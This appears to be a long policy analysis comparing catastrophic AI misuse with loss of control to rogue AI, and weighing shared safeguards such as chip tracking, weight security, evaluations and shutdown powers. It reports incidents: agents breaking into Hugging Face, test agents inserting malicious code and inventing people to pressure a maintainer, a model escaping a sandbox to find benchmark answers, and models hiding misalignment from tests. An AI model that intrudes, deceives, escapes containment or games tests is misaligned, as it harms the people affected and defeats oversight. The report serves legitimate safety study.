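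The word "default" describes what MIRI expects if someone builds superintelligence soon with methods like today's, and does not indicate how likely anyone is to build it. A person could accept the claim in full and still expect misuse to cause the next catastrophe, since a much weaker system might help someone make a weapon first.

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made the same case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's central claim as a prediction that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. A review in Lawfare objects that the risk of extinction depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before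 anyone builds the first superhuman system.

The Hugging Face incident is mostly evidence about how hard alignment is. A leading developer's models did something nobody there wanted, which gives some support to MIRI's view. It is much weaker evidence that a rogue system would defeat humanity, because people were able to stop the agents. MIRI would answer that superintelligence is a different kind of opponent. That may be right, but then today's incidents provide the least evidence for the part of the argument that makes loss of control so much worse than other dangers.

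### 80,000 Hours: rogue AI first, human power close behind

80,000 Hours ranked power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third in a list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January. A separate list of AI dangers in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* begins with the same three and puts "catastrophic AI misuse" sixth. The 80,000 Hours site menu lists catastrophic misuse as an "emerging priority" and the top three as "core problems".

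80,000 Hours' main worry about AI misuse is biological weapons, and much of that worry falls under engineered pandemics, which it ranks third. That entry also covers diseases that someone might engineer without AI, so the list gives no clear rank for mass harm by small groups and doesn't show that 80,000 Hours cares little about terrorists with AI.

The ranking also depends on where an additional person could do the most good, not just on how likely each disaster is. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours explains that it looks for problems that are large, neglected and solvable. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens of people work on many other AI risks. A danger can therefore rank higher because it is neglected, even if nobody has raised its probability. In 2025, the organisation was unsure how likely or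 severe power grabs were, but thought that working on them might matter even more than working on AI takeover, partly because so few people were doing so. It added that the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it.

80,000 Hours calls loss of control "perhaps the greatest risk of all" in terms of size, and also the least understood. It compares the problem to 100 chimpanzees trying to manipulate 10,000 humans, because billions of people might one day have to control trillions of AI systems that run almost every part of the economy. The comparison makes it plausible that people would lose such a contest, but expecting the systems to seek one requires a separate argument about their goals.

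80,000 Hours lists reasons for doubt. AI systems may prove easy to steer, slow progress might give researchers time to correct problems, and several powerful systems controlled by different parties might keep one another in check. The organisation still thinks the risk is high enough to deserve far more attention, and it describes the Hugging Face break-in as possibly the most important early warning so far.

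80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* gives two reasons to think that some forms of misuse are less threatening than they seem. First, even the most damaging cyberattack would not by itself come close to causing extinction, though it might give someone access to nuclear or biological weapons. Second, large companies and governments currently seem likely to control any AI that could invent new weapons of mass destruction, so terrorists or rogue states are less likely to have it. The attacks of autumn 2026 weaken the second reason somewhat, because the attackers did not need a leading laboratory's cooperation, but breaking into a company is much easier than inventing a weapon.

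States are harder to dismiss as a threat because they have laboratories, money and a record of building weapons of mass destruction. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at one in three, and thinks new weapons of this kind would make such a war more likely to end in extinction.

Some public statements avoid choosing between the two routes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for time to study the risks of AI to both democracy and humanity. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration does not specify how extinction would happen, so people who feared terrorists and people who feared rogue machines could both sign it. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio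 recalls that he signed both the letter and the declaration, and that his fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun publicly disagreed with them.

### When the machines do as they are told

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has examined what could go wrong if developers solve alignment. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* summarises a longer report, Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. Martin uses "misuse" for any existential catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions, including reckless ones. He rates three categories by how severe and how plausible they are:

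- War, in which AI makes conflicts more likely or more destructive, gets high severity and moderate plausibility.
- Totalitarianism, in which one ideology gains permanent control of most of humanity, gets moderate to high severity and low plausibility.
- Decay, in which society becomes fragile without any single disaster, gets low to moderate severity and high plausibility. It includes a world where small groups can easily obtain devastating weapons.

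Martin ranks war first because people at war have so often used new technologies for destruction, and because he thinks AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberweapons will soon be feasible. These depend heavily on software, while drone swarms or orbital weapons also require building a great deal of hardware.

Martin concludes that war is "the biggest threat" among forms of misuse. His report leaves out AI takeover, so he isn't claiming that misuse is worse than rogue AI. He also describes his scores as "initial intuition and judgement", meant for choosing what to study next.

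Martin gives totalitarianism a low rating and 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration second, but power concentration is the wider category, so it is bound to be more likely. Martin considers an ideology that takes over the world and permits no resistance, and he observes that totalitarian states are rare. 80,000 Hours replaced its older page on stable totalitarianism because it had come to worry about a wider set of cases, in which a few people gain dangerous power without creating a totalitarian state in the traditional sense.

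The underlying disagreement is about whether alignment will succeed. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that people will fail to control superintelligence. An army or a dictator could then misuse a controllable superintelligence only in the other 10% of cases. For someone who puts the chance of failure at 10%, human choices decide the outcome in the other 90%. So a person can move from MIRI's order towards Martin's subject just by becoming more optimistic about engineering. This argument does not apply to misuse of weaker systems, which could happen whether or not alignment succeeds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) avoid choosing between the two, arguing in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI and aligned AGI in the wrong hands both pose severe risks.

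### What experts expect by 2030

The largest recent comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. The panel was broader than the existential-risk community. It included staff of government AI safety institutes, university professors and risk managers at financial companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

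Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe for the four risks most relevant to this report.

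| Risk | Without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Experts rated both kinds of misuse only slightly higher than misalignment. The confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks without new safeguards runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and the figure for misalignment is well within it. Experts also rated only the subjects they knew, so each figure comes from a partly different group of people. The category with the highest figure, dangerous capabilities, includes both rogue AI and misuse.

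The threshold for "catastrophic" matters even more. An outcome could qualify by killing more than a million people, costing more than $100 billion, or doing comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack could therefore qualify without killing anyone, and human extinction would fall in the same category as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in may belong with harms on the scale of 100 million deaths. They also compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%.

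The study is good evidence that many experts see misuse as at least as urgent as misalignment over five years, but poor evidence about which is more likely to end humanity's prospects. It also predates the Hugging Face break-in by eight months and the NCSC's warning about AI-assisted attacks by a year, and nobody knows how those events would have affected the panel's judgements.

The figure for power centralisation is harder to interpret because the category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as anything resembling a coup. To explain why the risk might persist despite safeguards, Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is now spread out because economies and states need people's labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaced what people contribute, those checks would weaken, and safety features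 in a model would not restore them.

Respondents to an earlier survey were also more concerned about misuse than about rogue AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how concerned they were about eleven scenarios. 80,000 Hours reports that 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Neither of the two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals was in the top five. But false information such as deepfakes came first, at 86%, which suggests that many respondents were thinking more about likelihood than severity.

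The result changes when the question is about existential catastrophe. Martin draws on a 2019 survey in which Clarke and others asked researchers to assign probabilities to different AI disasters. Going by the median answers, about 40% of the probability went to war, misuse and "other" scenarios, with "other" alone taking 20%. That leaves most of the total for three kinds of AI takeover. The survey is old, and respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7. Still, it fits a pattern in which people give more weight to rogue AI when they consider permanent disaster and to misuse when they consider great harm soon.

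### How a small chance can outweigh a large one

An invented example shows why the two questions lead to different orders. Suppose misuse has a 5% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and rogue AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected loss:

- Pandemic: 5% × 10 million = 500,000 deaths.
- Rogue AI: 1% × 8 billion = 80 million deaths.

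Rogue AI is less likely than the pandemic, but its expected loss is 160 times as large. If the chance of extinction were only one in 100,000, the expected loss from rogue AI would fall to 80,000 deaths and the pandemic would rank first. The expected losses are equal when the chance of extinction is about one in 16,000. Two people who agree entirely about pandemics could therefore rank the two risks differently because they disagree about the chance of extinction.

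This calculation counts only people alive today. 80,000 Hours argues that future people also matter, and compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. For people alive now, the second war is about 1% worse. But if the survivors of the first could rebuild, only the second would prevent every later generation from existing. Using deliberately simplified numbers, 80,000 Hours assumes one generation per century for 100 million years, or a million future generations.

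With that multiplier, extinction in the invented example would mean the loss of 8 quadrillion lives, assuming 8 billion people in each generation. Even the 0.001% chance of extinction then gives an expected loss of 80 billion lives, against 500,000 for a pandemic from which humanity recovers. The chance of extinction at which the two expected losses are equal drops to about one in 16 billion. At that level evidence hardly matters, because nobody could show that a risk is that small. Readers who find this absurd may reject the huge multiplier, perhaps because they doubt that humanity would otherwise last so long, or because they think we owe less to people who may never exist.

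Concern for future generations gives extra weight to any permanent catastrophe, whether rogue AI or people cause it. A terrorist's pandemic that killed everyone would get the same extra weight as a rogue AI that did so, and a dictatorship that never ended would also get a large amount. Ordinary terrorism and cyberattacks would not get this extra weight. This helps explain why 80,000 Hours can rank rogue AI and extreme power concentration so close together while treating cyberattacks as a lesser concern.

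Whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe deserves its own estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a catastrophe from a permanent end state. If P is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity, having suffered it, still avoids every permanent end state, then the existential risk that involves the catastrophe is P × (1 − Q). Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of happening and a 99% chance of recovery, while a rogue AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening and a 50% chance of recovery. The pandemic contributes an existential risk of 0.1%, and the AI disaster contributes 1%, ten times as much.

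Recovery might be harder after a disaster caused by rogue AI than after one caused by human misuse. An epidemic can end on its own, and the people who started it may be dead or in prison. A capable AI system that had caused a disaster might still be running, and might work to prevent survivors from regaining control. But nobody has seen such a system, so this comparison is uncertain. 80,000 Hours thinks an engineered pandemic could kill more than 90% of the population, and nobody knows how well the survivors would rebuild.

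The complete calculation should also include permanent outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, which a ranking by deaths alone would miss. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, or a ruler might entrench himself without mass killing.

Timing can also change which risk comes first. Someone can misuse a model that exists today, whereas MIRI's main fear depends on systems that do not yet exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that many of the most dangerous capabilities may arrive before AI transforms society. A government might reasonably deal with misuse first if it had decades to prepare for rogue AI. But 80,000 Hours thinks AGI could arrive by 2030, which would leave little time to deal with one before the other.

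### Can such numbers support a ranking?

One complaint about lists like MIRI's is that they hide differences of scale. "Misuse" could mean a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars or a disease that kills everyone, and "war" could include a conflict from which the world recovers. Barnett and Scher rate four government strategies as low, middling or high on each danger, and the same rating may cover losses that differ by a factor of thousands. An official who had to accept more of one danger to reduce another could not tell from the ratings how much to accept.

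Because the ratings are separate, readers can give more weight to whichever danger they think is worst. MIRI's preferred strategy also rates low on three of the four dangers, so the exact weights matter less for its own recommendation. But an official who has already ruled out that strategy must choose among strategies with larger trade-offs, and needs to know the scale.

A more serious complaint is that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to rank anything by, and they do vary. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures. The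 audience at the Harvard event answered a similar question before the discussion began, and their mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend and the wording was slightly different, but a tenfold gap between the two groups' medians shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds individual estimates, including 20% from Bengio and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both for catastrophe defined more broadly.

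Even a precise figure would not show which of the two risks ranks higher, because these questions do not separate the routes to catastrophe. A researcher who answers 5% may be thinking of rogue AI, a biological weapon or a war.

Bengio replies that disagreement among experts is a sign of great uncertainty, and that with so much at stake, this uncertainty is reason enough for more research. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that people do not need to be certain before acting on a meaningful chance of an existential disaster. Both are good reasons to work on the problem, but they do not show that it should come first, since someone could make the same argument for engineered pandemics.

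A better reply, using the invented example, is that extinction ranks ahead of the 10-million-death pandemic as long as its chance exceeds one in 16,000, whether the true figure is 3% or 50%. A ranking can therefore stay the same even when the estimates are very poor, if one possible loss is far larger than the other. To change the order, the critic would have to argue that all the estimates are hundreds of times too high. Saeri and colleagues do note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, but even an estimate a hundred times lower than 3% would be above the threshold.

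This defence fails when the disasters being compared would all be permanent. If rogue AI, an engineered disease and an unshakeable dictatorship could each end humanity's prospects, the losses are similar in size, and the ranking depends on the uncertain probability estimates. These three risks take the top three places on 80,000 Hours' list, which the organisation describes as its "best guess".

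## Why can one rule reduce both risks?

One rule can reduce both risks because misuse and rogue AI depend on some of the same things. Both require a highly capable model, the computing power to train and run it, access to its weights, and dangerous abilities such as hacking. A rule that makes any of these harder to obtain can hold back both a terrorist and a rogue system, so people may support it even if they fear only one of the two risks.

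### The steps both routes share

Nobody can misuse a model, or lose control of it, until a developer has built it. After that, the model needs chips to run on. A criminal group with a stolen copy has to find chips, and so does a system that has copied itself out of its developer's reach.

The abilities overlap because many are useful for almost any purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment with an AI system that designed medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules. Researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. They had changed only the system's goal, and it was as good at designing molecules as before. They did this on purpose, but a fault in training could also give a capable system a harmful goal.

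A rule about chips or weights limits what people and AI models can do, without making people less violent or models better aligned. Teaching models to follow their developers' intentions targets the models' goals, but it is not a remedy for both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current ways of doing this plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

The spread of powerful models gives terrorists more to misuse and also raises the risk of rogue AI. Barnett and Scher point out that even a model that is no help with weapons may be good at AI research, which would let more groups build frontier systems of their own. The more such groups there are, the harder it is to get all of them to pause if the systems start to look uncontrollable.

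### Tracking chips and large training runs

Chips are convenient to regulate. Barnett and Scher explain that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, that chips in such numbers are easy to detect, and that few companies supply them. A government that knows who is conducting large training runs can step in before a dangerous model exists. It could prevent a hostile group from training a model for an attack, or halt a developer's run before it produces a system that could resist being stopped.

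*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by 25 researchers including Bengio and Hinton, recommends that regulators monitor the use of supercomputers and keep a register of frontier systems. These measures are meant to address both malicious use and an irreversible loss of control.

Tracking could also help after training. Barnett and Scher suggest "know your customer" rules, which require companies to check whom they are dealing with, as one way to find and shut down an AI system that has escaped. If companies that rent out computing power had to make these checks, the checks would also hinder a criminal using a false name.

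Chip tracking becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimate that training methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 640 of the same chips in three years (10,000 ÷ 2.5³). A rule that applied only to runs with thousands of chips would no longer cover it.

This probably matters more for misuse than for rogue AI. A terrorist may be content with abilities that the best models had three years earlier, but developers will probably still need the largest clusters of chips to build the superintelligence that MIRI fears.

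### Protecting the weights

Good security can stop a thief from copying a model or the model from copying itself. For example, a limit on how much data can leave a developer's servers would slow both. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want governments to be ready to require security that can withstand state-backed hackers.

Guarding only against outsiders would not protect a developer from its own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that companies are giving agents a growing share of their AI research, and it treats misaligned agents as a new kind of insider risk. Such an agent might do great damage without escaping the company's systems, for example by tampering with the data used to train its successor so that the next model is misaligned too. Protection against rogue AI therefore has to include limits on what a company's own agents can read and change.

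Theft of model weights can also raise the risk of rogue AI indirectly. Barnett and Scher argue that it would let more groups compete at the frontier, and that developers in a close race have less time to study alignment or notice signs of danger.

Keeping a model's weights secret helps protect against misuse only for a limited time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports findings from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern continues, guarding a closed model's weights will keep its hacking abilities from criminals for about half a year, which at least gives companies time to repair their software. Protection against a model's own escape does not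 expire in this way, because a misaligned system would still be dangerous on the loose even if someone else had published an equally capable one.

### Capability evaluations and testing before release

A model that cannot break into computers cannot do so for a criminal or on its own initiative, so a low score on a hacking test is reassuring about both risks. If the score is high, the developer has to deal separately with who can get hold of the model and what the model might do when nobody has told it to attack.

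AISI encountered rogue AI behaviour while testing for human misuse. In July 2026, it gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters to test what they could do for a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the task and took action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

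Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm, and it is unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Faulty instructions had also led some of them to think the challenge had no legitimate solution. Even so, a test of how useful the models would be to criminals also provided evidence about what they might do without a criminal directing them.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues explain that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails may succeed in a slightly different setting or with later improvements. This limits evaluations for both risks, but rogue AI is especially difficult to test for. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites evidence that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising tests. Testers can pose as terrorists to see whether a model helps them, but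 staging a convincing chance to escape is much harder.

Testing a model just before release is early enough to address misuse by outsiders, but it can be too late for rogue AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them. A rule meant to cover both risks has to apply before a company uses a model internally. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want outside auditors to have access from the start of development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models the company releases, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight.

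Testing also achieves little unless someone has to act on the result. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and planned to publish the model's weights by the 27th. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, they also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot went on to publish the weights. K3's modest scores may have justified that, but even after the agencies' tests, the decision remained Moonshot's.

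### Removing dangerous material from training data

Moonshot took more care with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the text and environments used to train the model. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

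Moonshot's cuts to the model's hacking skills had a small effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new model would have gained over K3, or about a sixth. An attacker could also use another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

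Moonshot presented the cuts as protection against misuse, but a rogue system would need the same skills. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model with less hacking skill should be less able to break out, although it may be just as inclined to cheat.

This measure has an advantage over most others for open-weight models, which a developer can't monitor or recall. If the model never learned a skill, every copy will lack it unless somebody trains it in.

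### Reporting incidents and shutting systems down

Incident reports come too late to stop the event they describe, but they can help prevent the next one. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff ended all test runs within about an hour. AISI then told GitHub, where the agent had posted its code, and contacted others who were affected. It is now restricting its agents' internet access and adding monitoring that can block them during a test. These controls would also hinder a dishonest employee who tried to use the agents against someone.

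It makes sense for one reporting system to cover both risks because victims, as at Hugging Face, often cannot be sure what has attacked them. A duty to report malicious attacks might not have applied to OpenAI, while a duty to report malfunctions would not cover attacks by criminals. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a single early-warning and response system for misuse, loss of control and risks that build up across the industry. It acknowledges that a state could abuse the information this system collects and suggests legal limits on its use.

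The power to shut a system down applies later, once a model is in use. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and so about misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

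Cutting off customers would stop a rogue system from acting through their accounts, but copies inside the company could keep running. After the Hugging Face break-in, according to TechSpot, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. To address both risks, a shutdown power therefore has to cover internal copies and training runs as well as public access. It would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or about a rogue system that had spread to computers nobody could identify.

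### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the danger

Shared steps allow one rule to work against both risks, and they also make such a rule easier to pass. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) borrows the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal scholarship for cases where people accept a rule without settling why it is right. It recommends such agreements between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. People who fear terrorists and people who fear rogue AI could reach the same kind of agreement.

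MIRI makes this kind of argument for an "off switch", by which Barnett and Scher mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They want governments to use it one day for a moratorium that might last decades. But they accept that there is not enough political will for a moratorium now, so they mainly ask governments to prepare the means to impose one.

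Barnett and Scher then appeal to people who doubt that misalignment is a serious danger. To halt AI development, a government would have to know where the chips are, judge which models are dangerous, and have the authority to stop a project. They argue that the same abilities would help to keep dangerous models from terrorists and to prevent AI from destabilising relations between countries. Developing the ability to halt AI does not commit a government to using it, so they think even people who reject their view of misalignment should support developing it.

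This is convincing for much of the equipment. Someone who fears only terrorism has good reason to want secure weights, a record of large training runs and a way to withdraw a model quickly, but much less reason to want the power to stop all frontier development for decades, which Barnett and Scher consider the key to their plan. They suggest that the off switch could have several levels, and that the response to misuse might differ from the response to a rogue system. Someone who doubts the risk of rogue AI could then support the lower levels and oppose the highest one. Barnett and Scher also concede that an authoritarian government might abuse the switch, and they hope that control by many countries would prevent this.

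Bengio, Hinton and colleagues seek agreement by proposing rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability. People who expect slow progress can accept these rules because they think the rules will rarely apply, while people who expect fast progress get strict requirements in time.

A company and a government can agree that a power should exist but disagree about when to use it. Anthropic complied with the June order but objected to it because the jailbreak it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government a legal power to block unsafe deployments.

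### Two invented rules

An example with invented figures shows why a rule that covers both risks may attract more support than a stronger rule against one. Suppose that over some period the risk of a catastrophe is 2% from misuse and 3% from rogue AI. Rule A would prevent 40% of the misuse risk and 20% of the rogue AI risk. Rule B would prevent 50% of the misuse risk and none of the rogue AI risk. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each rule removes, according to three people.

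| Who is judging? | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who accepts both estimates | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Someone who puts the rogue risk at zero | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Someone who puts the misuse risk at zero | 0.6 | 0 |

The person who fears only misuse prefers rule B but would still rather have rule A than nothing, while the person who fears only rogue AI has no reason to support rule B. If neither group has a majority, rule A may be the only one that can pass. People also don't need to be very worried about rogue AI to prefer rule A. For a person who accepts the 2% figure for misuse, rule A is better if the rogue risk is above 1%.

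These figures leave out the burden the rules impose. Suppose all three people think rule A's burden is as bad as 0.9 percentage points of risk. The person who accepts both estimates would still want the rule, because they expect it to reduce risk by 1.4 points. The other two would now oppose it, because they expect reductions of only 0.8 and 0.6 points. Covering both risks brings the two camps together only if each camp thinks the reduction in the risk it worries about outweighs the whole burden.

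### Is the overlap real?

Proposals may mention both risks out of habit or to attract supporters, rather than because the risks share causes. Authors do want supporters. Barnett and Scher, for example, count how to win over different groups among their most important research questions, and they ask which terms to use and which to avoid. But a rule designed to be popular may still work. One way to check is to imagine that only one of the dangers exists and ask whether the rule would still block a step towards it.

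| Measure | If misuse were the only danger | If rogue AI were the only danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and training runs | Helps, while dangerous models need many chips | Helps, and probably for longer |
| Protecting weights | Helps, until someone publishes a similar model | Helps, if the limits also apply to the company's own agents |
| Capability evaluations | Help, if someone must act on the results | Help less, because a model may hide what it can do |
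| Testing before public release | Helps, if a bad result can stop the release | Helps little, because the danger can begin inside the company |
| Incident reporting | Helps to prevent the next attack | Helps to prevent the next escape |
| Removing dangerous training data | Helps a little, on Moonshot's figures | Helps a little, by making escape harder |
| Power to shut systems down | Helps, if the developer hosts the model | Helps, if it reaches internal copies in time |

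Chip tracking, protection of weights and shutdown powers most clearly reduce both risks, because each can physically block a step towards catastrophe, whether a rogue AI or a human takes it. Testing only before public release mainly guards against misuse, even if its supporters also mention rogue AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that regulators design risk-based rules mainly for foreseeable misuse and safety failures, and much less for misalignment. Adding "loss of control" to such a rule's stated purpose would not enable it to stop an agent inside a developer's network.

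*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues for analysing the two risks separately. It finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible on present evidence. Regulators with limited money and staff need to know how strong the case is for each risk.

That is compatible with joint rules, but it means supporters must show how a rule affects each risk. In the invented example, rule A removes more risk than rule B because it prevents 20% of the rogue risk. If rule A prevented less than about 7% of that risk, rule B would be the better choice, even for someone who accepted both estimates of the danger.

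## When does protection against one leave or worsen the other?

An AI system that reliably does what people tell it to do is less likely to go rogue, but also more useful to anyone who wants to do harm with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present this as a dilemma. If developers fail at alignment, people may lose control of AI, and if they succeed, someone may use obedient AI to subjugate everyone else. Other protections have similar drawbacks. Keeping models away from criminals can concentrate power in whoever controls the models. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model does not cover what the model does inside the company before then.

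### The case that alignment helps malicious people

The dilemma concerns AGI, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define as AI better than people at virtually all intellectual work. They assume it pursues goals and could overpower humanity if it tried.

A misaligned AGI would be dangerous because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, as Russell illustrated with his coffee-fetching machine. Some philosophers doubt that this would lead to a takeover, because moderate power may serve most goals as well as extreme power, and fighting humanity would bring losses. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a far superior system would lose little in winning, and that more power is always useful for open-ended goals such as "maximise pleasure", unlike "have fun tonight". Other critics expect AGI to act on a collection of learned habits rather than pursue one goal consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum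 and Dung answer that it would probably still be able to plan, and that training could instil power-seeking habits too. They consider the argument for a takeover credible but not established.

An aligned AGI would give its operators the same power that a rogue AGI would have. Solving alignment would remove an obstacle to misuse on the largest scale, on the premise that such misuse needs an obedient system. A would-be dictator could not count on a misaligned AGI to follow a plan with many steps, let alone to hand him control of the country at the end.

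This premise is most convincing for long plans carried out by an autonomous system, and much weaker for narrow tools. For example, the drug-design system that researchers redirected towards chemical weapons in 2022 had no aims of its own that could conflict with theirs. Even with AGI, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a partly aligned system might obey well enough to carry out a single catastrophic act.

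### Why the trade-off is not inevitable

The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this depends on whose wishes count. An AGI aligned with a company's directors may ignore everyone else's interests, but if alignment means alignment with everyone whose interests matter morally, the definition no longer implies misuse.

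This shows only that the trade-off isn't logically necessary. Nobody knows how to align a system with everyone, and companies have little commercial reason to try, because they earn more from a system that serves paying customers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies and governments both have incentives to favour themselves.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might care enough about people not to overthrow them, yet not follow every order. But a partly aligned system could also pose both dangers, if it helped a malicious user and was still likely to attempt a takeover later.

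Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system's goals match people's present goals and then stay fixed, while a dynamically aligned system's goals change along with theirs. Suppose a hospital's AI system shares the staff's aim of treating every patient, and a new regime takes over the hospital and orders the system to turn away political opponents. A statically aligned system would keep treating them, while a dynamically aligned one would obey the order. But the static system would also resist the staff if they tried to correct a mistake in its original goal. Static alignment therefore carries more risk of rogue AI but less risk of misuse than dynamic alignment.

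### What today's techniques do

Developers most often align a model by having people or another AI model compare possible answers, then training the model to produce the kind they prefer. The usual aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including terrorists, and only harmlessness training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. That training is easy to defeat, because jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the three aims and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had taught it to refuse. They also quote the inventors of constitutional AI, one such alignment method, who acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

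In representation engineering, researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. The same procedure can therefore make a model more honest or less honest. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so anyone can use it on an open-weight model, but only the developer or a thief who has copied the weights can use it on a closed one.

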